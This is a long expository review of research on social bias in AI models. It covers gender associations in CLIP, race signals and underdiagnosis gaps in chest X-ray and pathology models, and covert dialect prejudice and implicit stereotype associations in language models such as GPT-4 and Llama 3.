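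For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", researchers took the images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women. This share accounted for 57 to 71 percent of the variation in how strongly CLIP associated the categories with women, depending on the test photographs. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on similar data, it accounted for about 64 percent. Results for race were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared with people who were not White.

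Girrbach and colleagues say this predicts 60 to 70 percent of the models' gender bias, but the figure concerns which categories lean more than others. As with occupations in word vectors, the correlation does not show whether the models exaggerate the differences. Some of the unexplained variation may come from indirect links, such as a word that often appears beside another word associated with women. Finding out what the images cause would require changing them and retraining the model.

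Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) analysed 1,344 images from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*. They found that the images underrepresented women and included stereotyped portrayals, but the extent varied by platform and prompt.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined internal associations with gender in models that take both images and text. These associations were about the same with and without alignment training, which suggests that they come from pretraining. They also differed from the associations the models had when given only text, so the researchers attribute them to the part that processes images. Changing a single colour in a picture shifted the association with gender about as much as switching to a different category of occupation, probably,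 the researchers think, because pink often appears in settings associated with women. These models seem to have an internal representation of gender that responds to proxies such as colour, though the captions they learned from may have helped to create it.

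## X-ray models that encode race

A program that looks for disease in chest X-rays can harm a group of patients by missing their illnesses more often than other people's. Such unequal error need not follow a stereotype. X-ray models are still relevant to Johnson's claim, because researchers studying them have made the most thorough search so far for the source of a signal of group membership that no human can see. Radiologists widely believe that it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

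Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to identify a patient's race from chest X-rays. They used three large collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University. These cover about 209,000 patients, most of whom had reported their race. They measured performance by the AUC, which for Black patients is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1.

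On new patients from the same collection, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. On patients from another hospital, it was between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks trained on smaller collections could also tell Black from White patients in chest CT scans (0.96), X-rays of the neck (0.92) and mammograms (0.81). All these networks learned from race labels, so the results show that the images contain information about race, but not whether a model trained to find disease learns it.

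### Explanations that fell short

Gichoya and colleagues tested one possible source of the signal after another. They asked how well a suspected source predicts race by itself, and how well the images still predict race when that source is held constant or removed:

| Possible source | AUC from the source alone | AUC from images |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 within groups of similar body mass |
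| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 among patients with no disease found |
| Bone density | – | 0.94–0.96 for Black patients, with the brightest areas clipped |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 | above 0.95 |

None of these factors comes close to explaining the result, although the tests are not conclusive. Body mass index is a single number, and an X-ray shows much more about a person's build. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that clipping the brightest areas may have left some bone visible. When they trained a network on data in which every racial group had the same diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, or balancing the data may have left too few images to learn from.

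They also tested whether the signal came from particular parts of the image. Covering any one square of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The area outside the lungs was more informative than the lungs, but neither matched the whole image. When they covered the regions that had most influenced a network's prediction, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

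Degrading the whole image did not isolate the signal either. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. The models could still predict race after either filter, unless the filtering was extreme. With high-pass filtering, they could do so even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise the pictures as X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and was better than chance even at 4 by 4. Adding noise reduced the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring reduced it to 0.64–0.72.

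### The settings of the machine

The signal might also come from how hospitals take the X-rays. A technician can image a standing patient from behind, or a bedridden one from the front with a portable machine, and the two pictures look different. If 60 percent of one group's X-rays and 40 percent of another's came from portable machines, someone who knew only the type of machine could guess the group with an AUC of 0.60. The type of machine would then be a proxy for race, though one such difference would explain only a small part of an AUC of 0.97.

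Gichoya and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely. They presumed that the hospitals behind MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert imaged all patients in the same way, and networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital site still detected race. Lotter (2024) disputed this in *Nature Communications*. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, credit Lotter with showing that technical settings such as the view are major contributors to the detection of race. According to the title of Lotter's article, mitigating these factors also reduces underdiagnosis bias. The settings are therefore a partial source of the signal, and hospitals can record and correct for them.

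In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) ignored anatomy and counted only how many pixels in each image had each shade of grey. Sutariya and Petersen report that these counts alone were enough to identify race. Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal in the average brightness of different tissues, but an average reveals little about how the shades are distributed. The counts do not show where the signal comes from, because both the patient's body and the machine's processing can affect the shades.

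Heart ultrasound gave a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos, even at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and did so poorly at other institutions. The paper's experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics known to differ between racial groups in large populations. X-rays may carry more information about race than ultrasound does, so these experiments do not show that X-ray models infer race in the same way.

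### Which patients the models miss

Before Gichoya's paper appeared, there was evidence that disease models make different errors for different groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH), separately and combined. The collections held 707,626 images in all. The networks received only the images. For each group of patients, the researchers calculated the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the model labels "no finding".

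In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection in the study with race and insurance data, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. In the NIH data, men and people over 80 had the highest rates instead, but the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying, and few of the relevant patients were over 80.

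Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed illness tended to have fewer false alarms. The models therefore erred towards calling these patients healthy. Models that were simply less reliable for these groups would also have called more of their healthy members ill. The labels could be part of the cause. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, so if doctors overlooked disease more often in some groups, the models would have learned from those mistakes.

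Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, offered another explanation. Black patients in MIMIC-CXR were on average five years younger than White patients, and 38 percent of their images showed no disease, compared with 29 percent. A model that applies one cut-off to everyone can make different errors for two such groups even if it separates ill from healthy people equally well in both. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and equal rates of disease:

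| Error | Test data | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients called healthy | CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Ill patients called healthy | MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Missed fluid around the lungs | CheXpert | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| Missed fluid around the lungs | MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |

The first gap nearly vanished, so it seems to have come mostly from differences between the patients. The second gap, for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), persisted. The first gap still matters in practice, because a hospital's actual patients are not resampled to remove those differences. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if a disease is rarer in one group, because people whose illness is missed are disadvantaged either way.

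### Why a successful probe does not show use

These disparities and the discovery that X-rays reveal race suggest that disease models might recognise a patient's race and use it as a shortcut. To test this, Gichoya and colleagues trained a probe to predict race from a disease model's representations. The probe succeeded, and they concluded that such models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups.

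Glocker and colleagues repeated the test with networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. One had trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and another had random weights. On CheXpert, the probes achieved these AUCs:

| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
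| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was no easier to predict from a network trained to detect disease than from one trained to recognise dogs and cars. A probe can succeed because the image contained the information and the network did not destroy it, which weakens the case that a successful probe shows a disease model has formed a category for race. When Glocker and colleagues trained a network on disease, sex and race together, its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of the probes on disease models, so the disease models had left much of the available information unextracted.

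Even a perfect probe would not show that a model uses race. Take four invented patients, each represented by two numbers. The model adds the numbers to get a disease score, and the probe subtracts the second from the first to predict the group:

| Patient | Representation | Disease score | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ill, group B | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy, group A | (0, −1) | −1 | 1 |
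| Healthy, group B | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The probe identifies everyone's group, yet the group has no effect on the disease score. Both calculations use the same two numbers but combine them differently.

To see whether real disease models were like this, Glocker and colleagues examined the directions in which the models' representations varied most. The main direction separated ill from healthy patients, and they saw no obvious difference between racial groups along it. But in statistical tests, the final scores for pleural effusion were distributed differently for Black patients, even in the resampled data. They concluded that they had no strong evidence that the models used race, but might have missed a weak link. They did not change the racial information inside a model to test this.

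### Encoding and unfairness in 3,456 models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnosis, the patient attribute of interest, the training method and its settings. For each model, they measured how well a probe could predict the attribute and how much the rate of missed illness differed between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a similar approach, which looks for a correlation between how strongly a model encodes an attribute and how unfair it is.

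Models that encoded an attribute more strongly were also less fair. The correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, 0.82 for age and "no finding", and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlation alone does not establish this, because a training setting could affect both encoding and fairness, for instance by making a model extract more information of every kind.

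The researchers also tried to correct the models. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart missed it at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Adversarial training could close this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. This method adds a second network that tries to predict the patient's group from the first network's representations, and trains the first network to make the second fail. But a method that concentrates on the group with the worst results, without targeting the encoded information, could also close the gap, so removing that information is not the only way to reduce it. For "no finding", however, models with more equal error rates had probabilities that matched the true rates of disease less equally across groups.

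The corrected models often lost their advantage in new hospitals. Models that were accurate on MIMIC-CXR were usually accurate elsewhere too, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were less fair on outside data, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. For example, one model trained on CheXpert classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate, but on MIMIC-CXR that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

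A hospital choosing a model usually has no data from the other places where it will be used. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing from the original data alone, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Picking the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller fairness gaps on outside data than picking the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Of the six training methods, adversarial training gave the fairest results on outside data. The evidence for race is thinner than the number of combinations implies, because CheXpert was the only outside dataset that recorded race.

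### Removing race from large medical models

Many developers now start from foundation models, large networks that learn general-purpose representations before being adapted to a particular task. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found larger differences between racial groups in the representations of one such model than in those of a network trained on CheXpert. This finding alone does not show whether the differences affect diagnoses.

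Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this by intervening. They turned 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR into representations and trained a linear classifier to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia. They then subtracted whatever part of the representations a linear formula could predict from a patient's race, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost. They did the same for 23 other characteristics, in six models. Three of the results were:

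| Characteristic | AUC of a probe | Average loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing information about heart failure reduced performance the most, although heart failure was the hardest of the three characteristics to decode. How closely a characteristic was associated with the findings explained about half of the variation in performance loss, and how strongly it was encoded explained almost nothing more.

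Removing race also barely changed the racial gap, which Kim and colleagues defined as the difference in AUC between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups. The gap averaged 0.071 before the edit and 0.070 after it. They think it comes from differences between the groups in how findings appear and how common they are, and from chance variation in the smaller groups. CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with medical text, showed the same pattern. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the share of ill patients it called healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

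These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, perhaps because the studies used different methods. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks to hide demographic information, whereas Kim and colleagues edited finished representations and retrained only a linear classifier. A small neural network could still predict race from the edited representations with an AUC of 0.91. The two studies also measured different gaps. In Glocker's original MIMIC-CXR results, the AUC for "no finding" was 0.85 for both Black and White patients, yet the model classified 25 percent of ill Black patients and 19 percent of ill White patients as healthy. An edit could change such a gap without affecting the AUC.

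### The same question in tissue slides

Pathologists, who diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue under a microscope, do not expect to see a patient's race there either. Chen (2025), in *Predict Patient Self-reported Race from Skin Histological Images*, noted that researchers had studied demographic shortcuts much less in tissue slides than in radiology. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) has since examined 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients and 25 organs. Predictions based on representations from pathology foundation models reached average AUCs of 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. The AUC for race was higher in skin, at 0.728. Comparing only patients with similar diagnoses lowered the results modestly, so disease accounts for some, but not most, of the signal.

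Pathology slides carry a much weaker signal for race than X-rays do, but models that read them also make unequal errors. In a study described by Harvard Medical School, several major pathology models detected and distinguished cancers less well in some racial, gender and age groups. The researchers identified several possible causes and developed a training framework, FAIR-Path, that reduced the disparities. Written pathology reports seem to pose less of a problem. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* reports that when a model for locating cancers lost the few features it shared with a model for predicting race, its accuracy score for the three largest racial groups changed by at most 1.1 percentage points.

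### Removing a signal without knowing its carrier

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that anyone could make an X-ray model blind to race, because every part of the image seemed to reveal it. Later attempts have been more successful than they expected, though only in part. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that randomly altering the training images makes race harder to detect and improves fairness. Sutariya and Petersen, who already used such alterations and only frontal X-rays, tried removing the surroundings of the lungs as well. They trained disease models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert:

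| Images | AUC for race | AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to a rectangle around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Everything outside the lungs blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping the images slightly weakened the race signal and made the models almost no worse at diagnosis. Blacking out the surroundings weakened the signal further but made diagnosis noticeably worse. On new patients from MIMIC-CXR itself, neither change made much difference to how well a probe could predict race.

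In adversarial training, the second network searches for the signal, so developers do not need to know what carries it. But if they do not know, they cannot easily tell what else they are removing. A model can safely ignore the type of machine, but it needs information about an enlarged heart, even when both reveal race. When Kim and colleagues removed race together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the classifier lost information it needed for diagnosis, and the racial gap grew from 0.071 to 0.079.

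Developers also cannot predict whether the signal will return in a hospital with different machines and patients. They have to test for it there, which requires knowing patients' race. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend that medical image collections include self-reported race where possible, even though the models do not need it to make a diagnosis.

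## Language models that reject stereotypes when asked and still apply them

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with openly stated stereotypes such as "women are bad at managing people". But when they told it that Julia and Ben were running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and asked who should lead which, it tended to give the management workshop to Ben.

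A language model that rejects stereotypes when asked may still seem to apply them for several reasons. Alignment training may have covered only openly prejudiced text and left the model's behaviour in other situations unchanged, in which case developers would need more varied training examples. Training may instead have taught the model to suppress the stereotype only when a prompt is recognisably about a social group, and developers would then need a safeguard that more prompts can trigger. Or the indirect test may measure something other than a stereotype, in which case developers would need a better test.

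### Judging writers by their dialect

Sociolinguists use the matched guise technique to study attitudes to speech. People hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, and called their version matched guise probing. They gave models texts in African American English or standard American English and never mentioned race. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy".

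The texts were 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English. Because people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different things, Hofmann and colleagues repeated the tests with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. The two sets gave similar results, so the researchers combined them.

Each text goes into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be", and *P* is the model's probability for a particular next word. For paired texts, the association of an adjective *x* with African American English is

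*q*(*x*) = average over all pairs of log[*P*(*x* after the African American English text) / *P*(*x* after the standard English text)]

Here is an invented calculation for "lazy" with three pairs:

| Pair | After African American English | After standard English | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.4% | −0.69 |

The average is positive (0.14), so this model associates "lazy" more with African American English. The score compares the same word after two texts, so how common the word is in general does not matter.

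Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took their adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies from 1933 onwards in which Americans picked the five adjectives they thought best described an ethnic group. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which people had also chosen for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models did not reproduce the positive adjectives from those years, such as "musical" and "loyal", and added "dirty", "rude" and "aggressive".

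Hofmann and colleagues conclude that these stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. This comparison is loose because the people described a named group, while the models described the writers of tweets. A firmer comparison is within the models, whose adjectives were much more positive when prompts named Black people than when they used the dialect. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top five adjectives were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when it used the dialect.

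The models also matched writers with occupations. The average score across 84 occupations was −0.046, so a typical occupation was about 4.5 percent less probable after a text in African American English. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest associations with the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. The strength of this association accounted for 19 percent of the variation in occupational prestige.

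In a simulated trial, the only evidence was one of the tweets, presented as the defendant's statement. The models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence for 27.7 percent of African American English speakers and 22.8 percent of standard English speakers. These figures do not show how often a model would convict in a real case, because the tweets had nothing to do with a crime and Hofmann and colleagues adjusted for how probable each verdict was without any statement. But only the texts could account for the difference between the dialects.

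Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not adequately explain the stereotypes the models applied to speakers of African American English. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen or a missing "is", were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

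### What human feedback changed

Larger models were better at processing African American English, but they associated it more strongly with the stereotypes. They were less prejudiced when prompts named Black people. To study alignment training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training with human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They measured how favourable the top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how much more strongly a model associated the 1933 stereotypes with the group than it did other adjectives:

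| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, prompt names Black people | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, prompt uses the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Strength of stereotypes, prompt names Black people | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Strength of stereotypes, prompt uses the dialect | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Neither change for the dialect was statistically significant. The gap widened because the model's descriptions of Black people improved, so the experiment does not show that human feedback worsened the prejudice against the dialect. The comparison also isolates the effect of feedback only if the two models were otherwise trained the same way.

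Hofmann and colleagues think the prejudice survived because nobody trained against it. Developers know about open racism and filter it out of the training text or discourage it later, but common human feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. In a Stanford University article, *Covert Racism in AI*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri adds that developers seem to have ignored covert racism or not known about it.

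Some training steps may work against African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters remove a disproportionate amount of it from training text, leaving it in as little as 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score responses during preference training, often favour standard English. This could teach a model to avoid writing in the dialect, but it does not explain why the model calls the dialect's speakers lazy.

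### Pairing words with groups

Hofmann and colleagues relied mainly on the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which companies often do not reveal. Bai and colleagues therefore designed tests that use only a model's answers. Their word association test is based on the Implicit Association Test for people. A prompt gives the model two names or group words, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of other words, and asks it to write one of the two after each word on the list. For groups *a* and *b*, with stereotyped words *A* and *B*, the score is

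bias = (share of *a*'s words that come from *A*) + (share of *b*'s words that come from *B*) − 1

The bias score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 sorted seven science subjects and seven arts subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two arts, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

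Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight models that had been through alignment training: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four models based on Llama. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21, all except those involving Asian and Hispanic names. The bias was strongest when the models paired the word "black" with unpleasant words, guilt and weapons. It was smaller for African names, and for sexual orientation the models favoured gay people. As in the dialect study, larger models tended to be more biased.

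A second test used decisions that do not look discriminatory. For example, the model writes profiles of a Black and a White preschooler in a drawing competition, then suggests which should draw "painful" and which "joyful". A single answer is harmless, but if the model tends to give Black children the unpleasant word across many prompts, that suggests a stereotype. The models' decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and the exceptions this time were Buddhism and body weight. The bias was weaker than in the word test.

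To see whether the word test predicts decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt. The odds of a decision that disadvantaged the marginalised group were 2.68 times as high for each one-point increase in the word score. The connection is closer than researchers usually found between word vectors and applications, probably in part because the two tasks had matching content. But GPT-4 made the decision just after writing its word pairs, so it may partly have been staying consistent with them. Bai and colleagues caution that such a closely matched decision task may not resemble real use.

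### Whether the forced choice creates the bias

One objection to the word test is that it leaves a model almost no choice but to pair words with groups. On a standard benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98 percent of the questions that lacked the necessary information. The word test offers no such answer, which may explain part of the difference between the results of the two tests.

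A forced choice can also turn a slight preference into a high score. Suppose a model gives "white" a probability of 51 percent for every pleasant word and "black" 51 percent for every unpleasant one. If it always writes the more likely word, its score is 1. If it samples from these probabilities, its expected score is 0.51 + 0.51 − 1, or 0.02. The model's earlier answers in the list are also part of its input, so it may continue a pattern that began with one arbitrary choice.

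But neither effect explains why the pattern so often matches the stereotype. A model with no preference would pair "white" with the unpleasant words about as often as with the pleasant ones, so its score would average zero over many shuffled lists. The high scores are therefore good evidence that a preference exists, though they don't measure its strength well.

The models refused in about 20 percent of the decision tests and never in the word tests. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, argue that studies of this kind have confused refusals with performance on the task. Their method first models whether a language model gives a valid answer, and then, separately, whether that answer is correct for the task. This separation matters most for the decision test, where refusals were concentrated in the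 prompts about guilt and weapons.

Removing the comparison between two people reduces the bias. When Bai and colleagues described only one person and asked a yes-or-no question, GPT-4 agreed that female students should study science in 91 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent for the humanities. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found a similar difference with the paired tweets. Three models rated them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, they already scored those in African American English worse on nearly every trait, usually by a small or moderate amount. When they saw both versions together, the differences grew, by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

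The bias exists without comparison, though comparison increases it. Hofmann's adjective test also involves no comparison, since the model sees one text at a time. A test that uses comparisons may even be more realistic, because employers and moderators often have to rank people or texts.

### Race and colour inside Llama 3

"Black" and "white" are also colours, and a model might pair "black" with "revolver" because many revolvers are black. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) investigated how models interpret the two words. They wrote 9,232 prompts about unpleasantness, guilt and weapons. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, and implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself. The two kinds were similar in length, wording and content. Sun and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3 70B, which had only pretraining, with the aligned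 version:

| Task | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stated stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Same task, with words marked as colours | – | 93.6% |
| Same task, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% |

An unbiased model would score 50 percent on the pairing tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment training increased implicit bias while reducing explicit bias. Part of the increase in implicit bias may arise simply because base models do not reliably follow instructions. Some of their answers may be close to random, which would pull the base model's score towards 50 percent. Random answers from the base model cannot explain the difference between the last two rows, because both come from the aligned model. The aligned model leaned slightly against the stereotype when the names clearly referred to people.

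Sun and colleagues then looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B, using activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. They ran an implicit prompt and saved the model's representation of "black" or "white" at each layer. Next, they gave the model a question about what a masked word refers to, race or colour, and replaced the representation of the masked word with the saved one. The race-blind score is

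increase in the probability of "color" − increase in the probability of "race"

averaged over the layers. If both answers start at 50 percent and the replacement changes them to 60 percent for "color" and 40 percent for "race", the score is 0.10 − (−0.10), or 0.20. For the aligned model, the actual score was 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt explicitly mentioned colour (0.189). With names, it was −0.345, so the model could represent race when the context was clear. The base model's scores were all close to zero, which suggests that it kept both meanings open.

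From this, Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model has safeguards against racial stereotypes but does not apply them when it interprets "black" as a colour. They tested the idea by strengthening the racial meaning in two ways. One was to replace the representations of "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". The other was to train the model further on 431 examples in which ambiguous questions received answers about race:

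| Version of aligned Llama 3 8B | Pairs "black" with the negative word | Agrees with the stated stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3% | 61.1% |
| Representations replaced | 71.2% | – |
| Trained further, early layers | 42.3% | 11.5% |
| Trained further, late layers | 58.7% | 15.1% |

Replacing the representations worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. This suggests that the model determines a meaning early and that later layers then use it. As a side effect, further training of the late layers raised the share of responses without a clear answer from 0.7 percent to 17.4 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for the early layers.

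The intervention shows that the model uses its representation of race, but the evidence for the safeguard is less direct. Sun and colleagues did not identify any part of the model that acts as a safeguard. The original 8B model also agreed with 61.1 percent of the stated stereotypes, so its safeguards were weak even when the topic was obvious. The further training is hard to interpret too, because one of its examples taught the model that disparities in enforcement and corporate bias affect White and Black employees differently. The model may therefore have learned to talk about discrimination as well as to recognise race. Replacing the representations is a cleaner test, but it left most of the bias in place.

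The original behaviour also may not have been a racial stereotype. If the model treats "black" as a colour, its answer reflects what it has learned about the colour, and may not meet Johnson's condition that a social bias must take group membership as its input. Sun and colleagues judge bias from the reader's point of view, and count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. They leave open why the colour black has negative associations in the model.

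### The comparison with colour-blind policy

Sun and colleagues compare the aligned model with people who try to be fair by ignoring race. Social scientists have long objected to this approach. People who say they do not see colour can still hold negative beliefs about other groups, and avoiding the subject of race in schools, job interviews or legal documents does not remove existing inequalities and can make them harder to notice.

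The experiments with Llama similarly suggest that safeguards cannot respond to a racial meaning that the model does not represent. Bai and colleagues also warn against aiming for a model with no associations, because a "race-blind" model might be unable to recognise stereotypes. This conflicts with the idea behind concept erasure, that a model will treat groups more fairly if it cannot tell them apart.

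The comparison has limits. Sun and colleagues point out that people may avoid race for psychological or strategic reasons, which need not resemble how a model chooses between two meanings of a word. A colour-blind policy also affects people, who belong to groups whether or not anyone records it, whereas "black" in the word test may not refer to a person at all. Hofmann's dialect test is closer to the policy debate because each text has a writer, and the dialect serves as a proxy for race even though the prompt doesn't mention race.

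### Tests on newer models

The word association test still finds bias in more recent models, although some of them can now avoid much of it. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated it with 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study. They compared direct answers with answers that the models gave after working through intermediate steps, known as reasoning:

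| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most informative because the same model ran with reasoning on and off. The OpenAI figures compare two different models, which may differ in ways besides reasoning. Apsel and Jones instructed Llama to reason step by step.

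They also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not reduce these associations in the same way. If it merely weakened everything a model had learned from word statistics, it should have affected both kinds. The difference suggests that reasoning lets some models recognise a social stereotype and apply what alignment training taught them. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairs when prompted to reconsider them. GPT-4 had largely failed to do this when Bai and colleagues asked it to moderate its own answers.

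Reasoning had the least effect on the test of skin tone, which uses words such as "dark" and "light". Apsel and Jones suggest that the models may have interpreted these words in their non-social senses, which fits Sun's explanation. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole gap. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) had seven models pair positive and negative words with "cisgender" and "transgender", which have no everyday meaning apart from gender. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired the negative words with "transgender".

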